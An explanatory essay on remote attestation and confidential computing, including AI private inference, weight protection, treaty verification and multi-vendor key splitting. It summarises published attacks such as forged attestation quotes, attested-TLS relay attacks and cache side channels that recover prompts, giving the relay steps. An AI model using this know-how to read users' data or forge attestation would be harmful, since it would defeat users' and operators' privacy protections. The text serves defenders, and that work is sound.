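| Firmware signing | Security fixes | Existing firmware keeps running |

A strict verifier would reject all Intel machines after about a month. If the clinic used an AMD server with a saved certificate, the server might pass the clinic's own checks for years, since AMD's status information has no comparable expiry date. The drug checks would keep running, but nobody would be looking for new flaws or able to sign a fix. Intel's short expiry dates are therefore better for security, but they make it harder to keep a service running after vendor support ends.

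To restore the service, a successor would need the root key and either the device secrets or some other way to recognise genuine chips, so that it could certify them for new firmware. To fix flaws, it would need the firmware's source code, the signing key and engineers who understood the chip. The successor would have to get all of this while the vendor still had staff to hand it over.

### Escrow and succession

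Software customers sometimes ask a supplier to leave its source code with an escrow agent, who releases it if the supplier fails. Intel, AMD and Nvidia do not appear to have publicly committed to any such arrangement for their attestation keys. On its servicing page, Intel reserves the right to change the dates listed there and states that the page gives customers no new contractual rights.

The EU's eIDAS regulation requires companies that issue qualified certificates for electronic signatures to keep an up-to-date plan for closing down without interrupting the service. No such duty seems to apply to chip makers that issue attestation certificates, although a hospital may depend on those just as heavily.

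Escrow works better for source code than for keys. An escrow agent with a copy of the root key could forge attestations at any time, not just after a bankruptcy, and would be one more target for thieves and court orders. The vendor could reduce this risk by splitting the key among several organisations, so that none of them could use it alone. Device secrets are harder to protect this way, because the successor would have to use them whenever it certified a chip for new firmware.

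A simpler option for a vendor closing in an orderly way would be to issue certificates for all working chips at their final firmware versions and sign one last version table and set of revocation lists, with expiry dates several years ahead. It would then destroy its private keys and device secrets in front of independent witnesses. Customers would get no more fixes, and nobody could revoke a key that leaked later. But the clinic would know that no future owner could forge a report with the vendor's keys, and it would have a few years to move its records to other hardware.

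## AI services and agreements that depend on chip makers' attestation

The clinic uses attestation to protect its own records. AI companies use it to assure phone users that nobody can read their requests, and to stop the operators of rented servers from copying valuable models. Some researchers also want governments to use it to check whether other governments keep to agreements on AI. All these uses depend on keys that a chip maker controls.

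### Private inference

Inference means running a trained AI model to produce an answer. Phones cannot run the largest models, so an app sends the user's request to a server, whose owner can normally read it. With private inference, the model runs inside a TEE. The phone acts as the verifier and encrypts the request so that only the attested program can decrypt it.

Users take no part in this check. Meta writes the WhatsApp app that checks Meta's servers, and Apple writes the software that checks Apple's. Either company could ship an update that skipped the check, although researchers could examine the update and might notice.

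Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 on servers built around its own chips. It designs the chips, certifies their keys, signs their software and runs the data centres, so users have no outside vendor's signature to compare with Apple's and rely more on public disclosure. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, Apple records every production build in a public log, and its devices communicate only with servers whose measurements are in it. Apple has also commissioned an independent audit of its controls over the system that provisions the servers.

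In June 2026 Apple announced that it would run its most demanding requests in Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists the hardware as Intel processors with TDX, Nvidia GPUs and Google's Titan, a security chip that helps check a server as it starts. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) adds that Apple and Google wrote open-source host software for the service so that outsiders can inspect it. In July, InfoQ (2026) described the rollout as a preview, with Apple's own servers still running in parallel.

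Apple keeps an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the service, which should stop a thief from using a key taken from a second-hand server. For components that could leak user data, it also requires at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. Apple did not specify in its announcement which roots cover which components. If it requires attestation from both Intel and Titan for the processor, an outsider with a forged Intel quote would still fail the check. But Google makes Titan and operates the machines, so protection against Google would again depend mainly on Intel's keys.

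Meta's Private Processing summarises WhatsApp messages and suggests replies. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), last updated in October 2026, describes servers with AMD processors and Nvidia H100 GPUs. The WhatsApp app contains AMD's root key and the minimum firmware versions it will accept. The confidential virtual machine checks the GPU at startup and shuts down if the GPU's report does not match Nvidia's reference measurements. The app does not check the GPU itself, so its only assurance about the GPU is the AMD chip's attestation of the software that checked it.

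Meta has to enter the hash of each program in a log that Cloudflare, a network company, maintains and signs. Requests travel through an outside relay that hides who sent them, so an attacker who controlled one server could not pick out a particular person's messages. If a user allows web searches, the model is designed to send up to five short queries per prompt out of the TEE to Meta, in readable form but without the user's identity.

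*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2026), an outside security review by Trail of Bits, found that the attestation was not tied to Meta's own machines, so an attacker with a key stolen from any accepted AMD chip could have passed it. It also found that Meta's software did not compare the firmware version in a report with the version in the device key's certificate, so an attacker with an old version's key could claim to be running newer firmware. Meta now logs the device certificates of its authorised servers, which should keep out other people's chips, although Meta compiles the list itself.

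In attacks such as Mior, researchers made AMD's secure processor sign false reports without AMD's help, using the kind of control that Meta has over its own servers. Meta is therefore too optimistic when it says that defeating its attestation "would require collusion with our hardware vendors" and treats this as out of scope.

Meta also accepts that the H100 does not encrypt its own memory or the links between GPUs. Meta argues that the links are very fast and that nobody sells equipment to tap them. People made a similar argument about server memory before the interposer attacks.

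Chutes, one of the smaller companies that offer private inference, runs models on Nvidia GPUs. It warns that some systems attest only the CPU, which leaves the model and the requests readable to whoever controls the host. A service that attests both the CPU and the GPU depends on Intel's or AMD's root key for the CPU and on Nvidia's for the GPU.

Even Google, which designs its own AI accelerators and processors, relies on another chip maker for confidential computing. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reports that Google's first confidential TPU, an AI accelerator, runs alongside AMD processors. The likely reason is that Google's audited confidential software works only on x86 processors, the type Intel and AMD make.

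| Service | Operator | Who holds the processor's root key | Who holds the accelerator's root key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private Cloud Compute on Apple's servers | Apple | Apple | Apple |
| Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud | Google | Intel, possibly backed by Google's Titan | Nvidia |
| Meta Private Processing | Meta | AMD | Nvidia |
| Chutes | Whoever runs the host | Intel or AMD | Nvidia |
| Google's confidential TPU | Google | AMD | Presumably Google |

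An attacker may be able to read prompts without forging anything. Unmitigated Risk describes TDXRay, a 2026 attack that reconstructed users' prompts word for word from a TDX virtual machine. The researchers watched which parts of the processor's cache the program used while it split the text into tokens, the short pieces a language model reads. They did not break any encryption, and the machine's attestation would presumably have stayed valid. Apple says it does not rely on confidential computing alone against such attacks, and also applies its publication rules to the host's software.

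### Releasing a model to a rented server

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anybody who copies them can run the model without paying to develop it. A company that runs its model on rented servers may want to prevent the servers' operator from copying the weights.

The usual method resembles the clinic's. The server stores the encrypted weights, and a key broker, a service the model's owner trusts, releases the decryption key once the machine passes attestation. Nvidia published a reference design of this kind in March 2026.

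The broker has to check both the processor and the GPU. The security company CENSUS tested a combined check on Google Cloud, using Intel TDX and Nvidia H100. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) describes these steps:

1. The client checks the confidential virtual machine much as the clinic did. The Intel quote includes a hash of a certificate that the virtual machine has just created.
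2. The client opens an encrypted connection and confirms that the server is using the same certificate.
3. The virtual machine confirms that the GPU is in confidential mode, has it attested and returns a signed token.
4. The client validates the token with Nvidia's attestation service and applies its own policy.
5. The client sends its work over the same connection. A key broker would release the decryption key at this point.

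The GPU's attestation report covers its firmware but not its driver, which runs in the virtual machine and controls the GPU. CENSUS warns that a malicious driver could tamper with the encrypted link between the virtual machine and the GPU. The client has to use the Intel processor's attestation to establish that the driver is genuine, so a sound Nvidia report is of little use if the Intel attestation is false.

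CENSUS also concluded that Intel can derive a server's PCK and could re-sign an altered quote without breaking the certificate chain, though it thought this unlikely. CENSUS had shared the first version with Intel and Google for comment, and the revised version nine days later kept the claim. This is modest further evidence that Intel keeps the secrets it would need. Outsiders could not then rebuild Intel's TDX module and reproduce its measurement, so the model's owner had to accept the module as a black box.

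Like the clinic, the model's owner could instead seal the key to the machine, but then the owner could not withdraw it later.

Neither arrangement helps once the weights have been stolen. When verifiers reject a stolen device key, the thief can no longer use it to read prompts, but keeps any weights already decrypted. The broker should therefore demand more than a valid report, for example by releasing decryption keys only to servers that the model's owner has already listed. Even this would not stop every attack. Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted weights by observing encrypted memory.

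### A genuine GPU report from the wrong computer

In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues tested the combined check against an attacker who has an Intel device key. They attacked two applications that used Phala's dstack toolkit, one for hosting programming notebooks and the other a front end for a language model. They ran both without any TEE, supplied forged Intel quotes and presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer. Both applications passed the Nvidia check.

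The report came from a genuine GPU, and Nvidia's keys had not leaked. According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, the researchers could borrow the report because Nvidia does not bind a GPU's report to a particular virtual machine. Normally, the Intel quote compensates by showing that a trusted program requested the report from the GPU it was using. If the quote is forged, that program may not exist.

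Because Intel's memory encryption was weak, attestation could not guarantee that the expected code was running in a TEE. Nvidia also did not bind its GPU reports to the virtual machine using the GPU, so a report could describe a different GPU from the one doing the work. Binding the reports would have made it harder for the attacker to use one from a distant computer. An attacker who owned a suitable GPU could probably still have attached it to an unprotected computer and read the data there.

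The researchers said that they could read a customer's data and return incorrect output while attestation still appeared to succeed, The Hacker News reported, so the customer would have no obvious way to notice. Since September 2026, an attacker may not need to steal a key, because the DDRop interposer of De Meulemeester and colleagues makes a genuine Intel server report a false measurement.

zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* found that the library for checking Intel quotes did not check for revoked certificates. A customer relying on that version would have kept accepting quotes signed with a stolen key after Intel revoked the key's certificate.

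### Connections diverted to another machine

A client can also receive a genuine report from one machine and then send its data to another. Apps protect their connections with TLS, which begins with a handshake where the two sides agree on encryption keys. Attested TLS adds the attestation report, which many systems send during the handshake.

Sardar (2026), in *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful*, analysed seven ways of tying a report to the handshake, using ProVerif, a program that searches for flaws in cryptographic protocols. All seven allowed relay attacks. In the simplest version, the report contains only a random number from the client, and the attack goes like this:

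1. The attacker intercepts the client's attempt to connect to a genuine TEE.
2. The attacker opens a separate connection to the TEE and passes on the client's random number.
3. The TEE returns a genuine report that contains the number.
4. The attacker gives the report to the client, which accepts it and encrypts its data to the attacker's machine.

If the report also contains a hash of the TEE's public key, the attacker needs the matching private key. According to OffSeq's vulnerability database entry *CVE-2026-33697*, getting this key requires physical access or an advanced side-channel attack. Sardar stresses that the flaw matters even without physical access. Both statements can be true because some side-channel attacks need only software on the server.

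A TLS handshake produces several keys in turn, and the last ones protect the application's data. None of the seven methods ties the attestation report to those keys. Sardar recommends attesting after the handshake, once the final keys exist.

The affected systems include Meta's Private Processing, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI, two software packages from Privasys and a demonstration project under the Confidential Computing Consortium. Sardar's team first reported the flaw to a vendor in October 2025. The flaw received a severity score of 7.5 out of 10 in March 2026 and wide press coverage in July. That month, the developers of the demonstration project declared it vulnerable and archived it, and Edgeless published a security advisory.

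Meta's exposure is harder to judge. In slides from July, Sardar (2026) listed Meta's system among those that use only the client's random number. In its October paper, Meta says the report also covers the server's public key and that each connection uses a new key pair. If so, an attacker would have the much harder task of extracting the private key before the handshake timed out. However, Meta still attests during the handshake.

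Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* argues that the researchers broke a particular protocol construction, not the hardware or remote attestation itself. Anjuna sells confidential computing software, but its argument is fair, and developers can fix the protocol without new chips. Still, the attack is hard to notice because a remote verifier cannot tell from standard attestation whether somebody is relaying a TEE's reports, as *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out. Sakurai would also require proof that the machine belongs to a trustworthy organisation, so that an attacker could not divert the client to a machine in the attacker's possession.

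### How attestation compares with a written promise

An ordinary AI service gives its users a privacy policy, but the provider's administrators, or an intruder who gains their access, may still be able to read prompts in the server's memory or logs, and users would probably never find out.

With attestation, service operators and chip makers would have to do much more to read users' data in secret. To read WhatsApp users' requests, Meta would have to get a malicious program into the log, ship a malicious app or attack its own servers. With an ordinary service, it might only need to change a logging setting. AMD could certify a false key, but it would also need someone to divert the users' traffic. Unmitigated Risk describes this as a move from asserted trust to verifiable trust. It names Signal's private contact discovery as a success but argues that the technology is not yet good enough.

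Attestation's defenders are right that it helps protect users' prompts. It greatly reduces the number of people who can cheat, and a provider's use of public logs makes it riskier to attack all users at once. The case for relying on it to protect model weights is weaker, because the operator has the server in its own building and needs only one successful attack to get them.

### Checking agreements between states

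Governments also worry about relying on another country's chip maker. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, questions whether confidential computing can provide real digital sovereignty. The problem would be greater for rival states that used chips to verify a treaty.

If the United States and China agreed to limit the computing power used to train any one AI model, each would want to check the other's data centres without revealing its own models. In a simple scheme, every AI chip would sign a record of its work, and foreign inspectors would check that the signatures traced back to the chip maker's root key.

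*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests a more elaborate design, in which a processor that outsiders can audit would monitor the AI chip from inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent verification approaches, including security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices and programmes for whistleblowers. Using several would make cheating harder, because a false record from a chip would have to match the other evidence.

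The simple scheme is weak because the state under inspection can have legal power over the company that certifies the evidence. American data centres mostly use chips from American companies such as Nvidia, so China would be relying on evidence certified by a company that the US government might compel to certify false keys. American inspectors would have the same problem with Huawei if Chinese data centres used its chips.

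A state may also distrust foreign chips in its own data centres, because the chips might send out more information than the treaty allows or the vendor might stop certifying them during a dispute. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market under US export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors for remote access or control, and its chief security officer later wrote that they also had no kill switches or spyware.

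China published no technical proof of a back door, and the accusation may have been partly political. But Nvidia could not easily prove its denial, since outsiders cannot inspect everything in a modern chip. A government can refuse a foreign root key without finding a back door, simply because it thinks the vendor could be forced to misuse the key.

US Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of the House introduced a companion bill the same month. As introduced, the act would require, within 180 days of becoming law, a way to verify the location of export-controlled AI chips. Supporters would have to reintroduce any version that has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

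One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from within about 1,000 kilometres. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had developed optional location software for its customers.

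This method proves where the signing key is, which may not be where the chip is. A smuggler who extracted the device key could use an ordinary computer in a permitted country to answer the server while running the chip elsewhere. If the United States made location checks compulsory, China would have more reason to refuse Nvidia's keys as evidence under a treaty, because the United States would already be using those keys to enforce its export controls.

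## Ways to avoid depending on a single vendor

In most of the AI services above, as in the clinic's drug checks, a failure at a single chip maker can expose users' data. Engineers have tried to reduce this dependence by splitting secrets between vendors, checking who physically controls a machine, building chips from open designs and preparing to switch vendors quickly. Each approach protects against only some of these failures, and most require the clinic to trust somebody new.

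### Splitting a key between three vendors

Suppose the clinic stores the decryption key for its records in TEEs from three vendors. Assume that each vendor has a 10% chance of leaking whatever its machines hold, a separate 10% chance of becoming unusable, and no connection to the other vendors' failures. The clinic's risk then depends on how it divides the key:

| Arrangement | Chance that the key leaks | Chance that the clinic loses the key |
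|---|---|---|
| One vendor | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A full copy at each of three vendors | 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271 | 0.1³ = 0.001 |
| Three shares, all needed | 0.1³ = 0.001 | 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271 |
| Three shares, any two enough | 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028 | 0.028 |

Full copies are the worst choice for secrecy, because a thief needs only one of them. If the clinic needs all three shares, a thief does too, but then any one vendor can lock the clinic out. Requiring any two of the three shares protects against both theft and lockout better than relying on a single vendor.

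The two-of-three arrangement uses a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the key is 7. The clinic picks a random slope, such as 4, and draws a straight line that starts at 7 and rises by 4 at each step. The shares are 11, 15 and 19, the heights of the line after one, two and three steps. Anyone with two shares can work out the slope and follow the line back to 7. Someone with only the 11 cannot work out the key, because a line through that point could start anywhere. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, so that the size of a share gives no hint of the key.

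A clinic that keeps a backup of the key in a safe can reasonably require all three shares, because losing a vendor would cause a delay but no data loss. Without a backup, requiring two of the three is better.

### Signal's three-vendor service

The messaging service Signal built the best-known system of this kind. Connell, Fang and colleagues describe it in *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (2024). A Signal user who loses a phone can recover contacts and settings with a PIN. Since a four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possible values, Signal has to limit guesses, even by its staff. Earlier versions relied on one type of TEE to enforce the limit. The new version, Secure Value Recovery 3 (SVR3), used Intel SGX on Microsoft's cloud, AMD SEV-SNP on Google's and AWS Nitro on Amazon's, and needed all three to recover the data.

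A recovery works like this:

1. The user proves control of the account, for example with a code that Signal sends by text message. The phone then checks the attestation of a machine in each cloud.
2. The phone disguises the PIN mathematically and sends the result to all three machines.
3. Each machine adds one to its count of the user's attempts, combines the disguised PIN with a secret key it holds for that user, and returns the answer. It learns neither the PIN nor whether the guess was right.
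4. The phone removes the disguise and uses the three answers to rebuild the user's secret.

An uncompromised machine deletes its key for a user after a fixed number of attempts, *u*. If recovery needs *k* of *n* vendors, an attacker gets at most *nu*/*k* guesses, rounded down. With three vendors and a limit of 10 attempts, an attacker gets at most 10 guesses if recovery needs all three vendors and 15 if it needs any two. An attacker who breaks into all three systems can try PINs without limit and will soon find a short one.

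The servers cost $0.0025 per user per year, or about $1.25 million a year for 500 million users, and a recovery takes 365 milliseconds. The bigger drawback is that nobody can recover anything while any one of the three systems is down. Signal chose this deliberately and wrote that it would "happily discard every secret in the system rather than expose one". Phones keep their own copy of the secret, so if one vendor's system failed for good, they could make new backups elsewhere, and only people who lost their phones before then would lose data.

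Signal has since withdrawn SVR3. Signal's *Releases* show that its software library gained support for the production system in 2024, and Connell and colleagues reported that part of the system had reached millions of users. According to openSUSE's *File libsignal.changes of Package libsignal* (2026), which reproduces the library's release notes, Signal disconnected SVR3 from its apps in January 2025 and had removed it completely by 3 April. The notes give no reason. In February 2026, Signal was still updating the previous version, SVR2, which runs only on Intel SGX.

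The withdrawal leaves this approach without its main working example, though it is not evidence that the cryptography failed. Running the same service on three clouds and three kinds of TEE is also a lot of work for a small organisation.

### Whether vendors fail independently

The figures in the table assume that vendors fail independently, which is doubtful. Slashdot's *Intel and AMD Trusted Enclaves, a Foundation For Network Security* reports that WireTap and Battering RAM, another interposer attack, together broke Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP by exploiting the same weakness, deterministic memory encryption. Those were two of the three systems in Signal's design. The third, AWS Nitro, does not encrypt memory in this way, and *Physical integrity* concludes that it offers no protection against an AWS insider with physical access.

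If half of each vendor's 10% risk comes from a weakness that all three share, the chance of a leak rises from 0.1% to about 5% when all three shares are needed, and from 2.8% to about 5.8% when two of the three are needed. Splitting the key still roughly halves the risk compared with using one vendor, but requiring all three shares would reduce it a hundredfold if the vendors' risks were independent.

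A weakness shared by several systems doesn't necessarily let an attacker break them all at once, though. To use an interposer against Signal's design, an attacker would have needed people in the right rooms of Microsoft's, Google's and Amazon's data centres. Connell and colleagues also rely on the attacker having to break all three systems within the same period, because vendors patch many flaws quickly and users can replace their keys.

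The program itself is also a common point of failure. CyberInsider reports that researchers found two critical flaws in Signal's contact discovery service, a separate system that runs in SGX. One let a malicious server operator run code inside the enclave. If a program with such a flaw ran on three vendors' chips, the operator might be able to use it on all of them. The chip makers and cloud companies in Signal's design are also all American, so one government could send orders to them all.

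### Computing without assembling the key

Splitting a key protects it in storage, but the shares are normally combined when the clinic's program decrypts a record. If that happens on an AMD server, a failure at AMD exposes both the key and the record.

Threshold cryptography avoids this for a few operations, mainly signing and decrypting. Each machine does part of the calculation with its own share, and someone combines the partial results, so the full key never exists anywhere. Secure multiparty computation (MPC) extends the idea to any calculation. For example, two hospitals want to know how many patients they have on a certain drug without revealing their own numbers. The first has 30 and splits this into 12 and 18. The second has 50 and splits it into 45 and 5. One server receives 12 and 45 and adds them to get 57, while the other adds 18 and 5 to get 23. Together they announce 80, and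 neither server has learned either hospital's number. (As before, real systems use random shares from a huge range.)

Addition is fast because each server works alone. To multiply two secret numbers, the servers have to exchange data or prepare special random values beforehand. A large language model performs billions of multiplications for each word it writes, so MPC is far too slow for most AI services. *Physical integrity* also points out that the delay and network traffic make it harder to spread the machines around the world so that one attacker or government can't easily reach them.

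MPC suits smaller jobs such as managing keys. Phala proposes a key service that checks a machine's attestation and then issues the program's keys, which it derives from its own master secret. A program therefore gets the same keys on any approved machine, and its data survives the loss of the chip. If researchers break a generation of processors, the service can refuse the whole product line and issue new keys. Several nodes hold the master secret jointly through MPC, and each node also runs in a TEE. An attacker typically has to control two-thirds of the nodes, and the service survives the loss of up to a third.

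Phala does not explain how many nodes should use each vendor's chips, which decides whether the service depends on one vendor. Take nine nodes, of which any six can use the master secret:

- If all nine use Intel chips, a flaw in those chips can expose the secret, and the end of Intel's support can stop the service.
- If six use Intel and three use AMD, a flaw at Intel alone is still enough to expose the secret.
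- If Intel, AMD and a third vendor supply three each, an attacker has to break two vendors, and the service can lose any one of them.

The last arrangement has the same strengths as splitting a key two-of-three, and the same risk of shared weaknesses. The clinic would also have to trust the nodes' operators not to collude, as well as whoever sets the rules. In Phala's proposal, contracts on a blockchain determine which hardware and code the service accepts, so people who could change those contracts might approve a malicious program. Phala's documentation describes a design, so it is not evidence of how a running service would cope with a real breach.

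### Limiting what one machine can lose

A simpler option is for the clinic to keep its existing server but give it access to fewer records. The clinic's key service could encrypt each patient's record under a separate key and release only the keys for patients being seen that day. If the clinic has 20,000 patients and sees 100 of them in a day, a thief who impersonated the server for that day would get 0.5% of the records. The key service should also cap the number of keys it releases, much as Signal capped PIN guesses, because otherwise the thief could request the rest.

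Changing keys regularly also limits the loss. As with Secret Network's seed, however, a new key does not protect old records that a thief has already copied. A thief who still controls the machine will get the new key too.

Neither measure prevents a theft, but both work regardless of its cause, including a shared weakness that nobody has found yet. They add work for the key service, which must be reachable all day and becomes the most attractive target in the clinic's system. The arrangement also would not suit a program that searches all the records at once.

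### Intel's ownership endorsements

After the interposer attacks, several blockchain networks made emergency lists of approved machines. Custody endorsements would let an operator vouch for its own machines in a standard form that any verifier could check.

Intel's version is the Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE). Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026) set out the format in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, a draft internet standard from July. The process has four steps:

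1. When the operator sets up a server, the server gets a platform instance identity, or PIID.
2. The operator, or a company acting for it, signs a statement that this PIID belongs to a named owner. The name should preferably be a web domain that the owner controls.
3. The server's attestation evidence includes the same PIID.
4. The clinic checks the quote as usual, checks the signature on the endorsement, and compares the two PIIDs.

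If a thief extracts a device key from a second-hand server at home, quotes forged with it will carry that server's PIID, which no reputable operator has endorsed. Quotes forged with a key stolen from a server on the operator's list would still pass. Intel certifies the PIID along with the device key, so someone who controlled Intel's root key could also forge quotes that pass by copying an endorsed PIID into a false certificate.

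Endorsements made with Intel's tool last five years by default, and the format has no way to cancel them individually. Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter periods, perhaps with a renewal at each TCB recovery. An operator can also revoke its signing certificate, which cancels every endorsement under it, or reset the server to give it a new PIID. These remedies all depend on an honest operator. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026) point out in *Mind the Gap* that a dishonest operator could remove an endorsed server from the data centre, attach an interposer and keep passing the check until the endorsement expired.

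Intel has released the software in stages. The first version, announced by forum moderator Benny_Intel in *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, could only extract a server's identities. By July 2026, Intel's open-source tools could also sign and check endorsements, according to Bronk and colleagues, whose draft lists only Intel's tools as implementations. *Physical integrity*, written earlier in 2026, found no equivalent for AMD's SEV-SNP.

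Some cloud companies already vouch for their machines in their own formats. Microsoft signs a certificate for a virtual security chip in each confidential virtual machine on Azure, and AWS signs Nitro attestations for the same purpose. *Physical integrity* found no such signature on the ordinary TDX and SEV-SNP evidence from Google's virtual machines. Google was reportedly working on one for TDX, and its managed container service does issue signed tokens. On Azure, though, the chip's main measurement covers a layer of Microsoft's software beneath the customer's system, and outsiders cannot confirm that the running copy matches the published source code.

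### Witnesses and a second security chip

When an operator can't or won't sign an endorsement, the Proof of Cloud alliance, whose members include Secret Network, Phala and Oasis, sends people to inspect the machines. According to zkVerify (2025), another member, the alliance held its first official ceremony at the Devconnect conference and attested five machines at the hosting companies OVH and Leaseweb. Participants sent each machine random challenges, checked its TDX quote and compared their results.

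The alliance is designed to have three levels: human witnesses, a cryptographic link between the TEE and another security chip, and continuous monitoring. *Physical integrity* reports that only the witnesses were operating in the first half of 2026, and that the public could not yet query the alliance's register of machines. Phala says that customers can confirm the location of every node and detect relocated hardware "immediately", but this seems hard to do without continuous monitoring. A witness who saw a server in December cannot know where it is in March, and sending people to look at every processor would be impractical for a large cloud.

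The paper *Proof of Cloud*, which is separate from the alliance, proposes the cryptographic link and calls it data center execution assurance (DCEA). It uses a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip that records what software a computer loads as it starts. The cloud provider certifies the TPM, while Intel certifies the processor. The TPM and the processor each hold measurements of the same virtual machine's start-up, so a verifier can compare the two. The TDX quote also contains a fingerprint of the TPM's signing key, so the verifier can detect an attacker who pairs a quote from one computer with TPM evidence from another.

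DCEA can detect some attacks that an ownership endorsement cannot. When a customer rents a whole server, DCEA uses another Intel feature to measure the hypervisor, so the verifier can tell whether anyone has altered it. In the BadAML attack, hostile host software supplies the tables that describe a computer's hardware. These tables contain code that the virtual machine's operating system runs with access to the virtual machine's private memory.

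The researchers built DCEA for TDX on Google Cloud. It does not yet work with AMD's SEV-SNP, which measures the software at launch but has no registers for what loads afterwards. Arm's design has such registers, but the researchers knew of no commercial hardware that runs it. DCEA is also harder to deploy than an endorsement, since the verifier must collect and compare two sets of evidence. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach think that Intel's simpler method may be enough for an ordinary cloud customer with a contract, and that DCEA is more relevant where the people running the machines do not trust each other.

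### Whether endorsements only move the trust

In the online discussion of *Physical integrity*, a reader asked whether its argument meant "TEE doesn't work, we should just trust GCE/Azure/AWS?" The author replied that the physical attacks work when an attacker has the machine, and that a signature from a guarded data centre addresses this problem. He accepted that a government could still put pressure on the data centre's owner.

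A cloud provider's signed endorsement that it has a server is more useful to some customers than to others. If a clinic adopted confidential computing because it did not trust Google, Google's endorsement gives it very little assurance. DCEA openly treats the data centre as a trusted third party and assumes that the operator values its reputation more than anything it could steal. But if the clinic sends its records to a small genomics company that rents servers from Google, the clinic's main worry is the genomics company. Google's signature is then a useful check, because it shows that the genomics company's employees have not put the server in their own office, and using it takes little extra effort once Google issues the endorsement.

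### Open designs and who makes the chips

Several projects publish their chip designs so that anybody can inspect them.

Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust, the small block of circuitry that holds a chip's identity and checks its first firmware. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced it in 2022 for use inside larger chips. Like existing processors, a Caliptra chip has a factory secret in its fuses. The owner can add random data, and the chip derives a second identity key from both. Someone who stole the factory records could not compute this second key, but they could use the factory secret to vouch for a false one. The owner therefore has to record the real key when the chip arrives and accept no other.

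OpenTitan, which Google and the British non-profit lowRISC launched in 2019, is a complete security chip with a published design. Its owner can install their own keys for approving the chip's software, so they don't depend on the maker for every update. The chip can check that a server starts with the right firmware, but it cannot replace SEV-SNP or TDX because it does not encrypt a running program's memory.

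Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley created Keystone, open software for building enclaves on processors that use RISC-V, an open instruction set. Different companies can make compatible processors, so a customer could change chip maker and keep much of the software. In its basic form, Keystone does not encrypt main memory, so an operator could read that memory with an interposer. Keystone also needs someone to certify the device key, and for a commercial chip that would most likely be the manufacturer.

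All owner-controlled keys pose a problem for a clinic that rents its server, because the cloud company is the owner. Caliptra could make Google less dependent on AMD, but if Google approves the firmware, the clinic may be relying on Google instead. A clinic that buys its own server gets the benefit directly, but has less need for a TEE because it is also the operator.

An open design also doesn't prove that a finished chip matches it. Only a few companies can make the most advanced processors, and a factory could add a hidden circuit. Customers can check chips by cutting them open and photographing them, but this destroys the chips, so they can only test a sample. If the factory had altered 5% of a large batch and inspectors could recognise every alteration, examining 50 random chips would have about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of finding at least one altered chip. If the factory had altered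 only the chip meant for the clinic, the inspectors would almost certainly miss it.

The Trustless TEE Initiative is trying to solve both problems, according to *Physical integrity*. One of its projects, involving the Belgian university UCLouvain, is a signing chip based on a physically unclonable function. Whenever the chip needs its key, it regenerates the key from tiny variations in its silicon rather than storing it, and probing these variations tends to destroy them. The vendor writes no secret into the chip and so has no record of one to lose, but someone trustworthy must still certify the public key before the chip leaves the factory. Another project, IRIS, inspects chips without destroying them, using infrared light that passes through silicon. Inspectors could therefore check the actual chip they are going to use, though only partly, because the images can show the layout of its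 larger blocks but not every transistor in a modern processor.

The signing chip is a four-year programme. The company Fabric Cryptography is leading work on a full TEE, which needs a feasibility study before construction can start. A clinic choosing a server in 2026 cannot buy either, and a small group making chips in low volumes would struggle to match Intel's prices or speed. The people who design, make and inspect the chips would also be new parties to trust, though with luck none of them could cheat alone.

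### Preparing to leave a vendor

The clinic can change vendors today if it prepares. It needs a verifier that can check the new machine, data it can open without the old machine, and some practice switching.

Moving to another cloud can require new verification code even if the chip stays the same. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues note that Trustee, an open-source verifier, treats TDX and SEV-SNP on ordinary servers and on Azure as four separate platforms. In their TrustMee design, each machine's evidence comes with the code that checks it, or a pointer to that code. The verifier runs the code in its sandbox and records the code's hash and, if available, its signer in the result. To add a vendor, the verifier's operator approves new checking code, without changing the rest of the verifier. This makes switching easier but doesn't make any vendor safer. The approval is essential because a malicious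 machine could otherwise supply code that accepts anything.

A group can also run the verifier together. Oasis' *Attestation Is not Enough* describes a network of validators that check each machine repeatedly and publish a joint decision. They can set stricter rules than the manufacturer, for example by excluding processors vulnerable to attacks that Intel considers out of scope. Validators must put down a deposit, which they can lose for misbehaving. Users no longer have to interpret the vendor's tables themselves, but they have to trust that enough validators are honest. The validators' checks also still start with the vendor's certificates.

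A chip should never hold the only key to the data. SVR3 kept users' data in the protected memory of several machines in each cloud, without sealing any of it to a processor, so one machine could fail without losing anything. If the clinic already gets its key from an outside service, it only needs to add a spare copy offline. Anyone with the whole copy could read all the data, so two people should each hold part of it.

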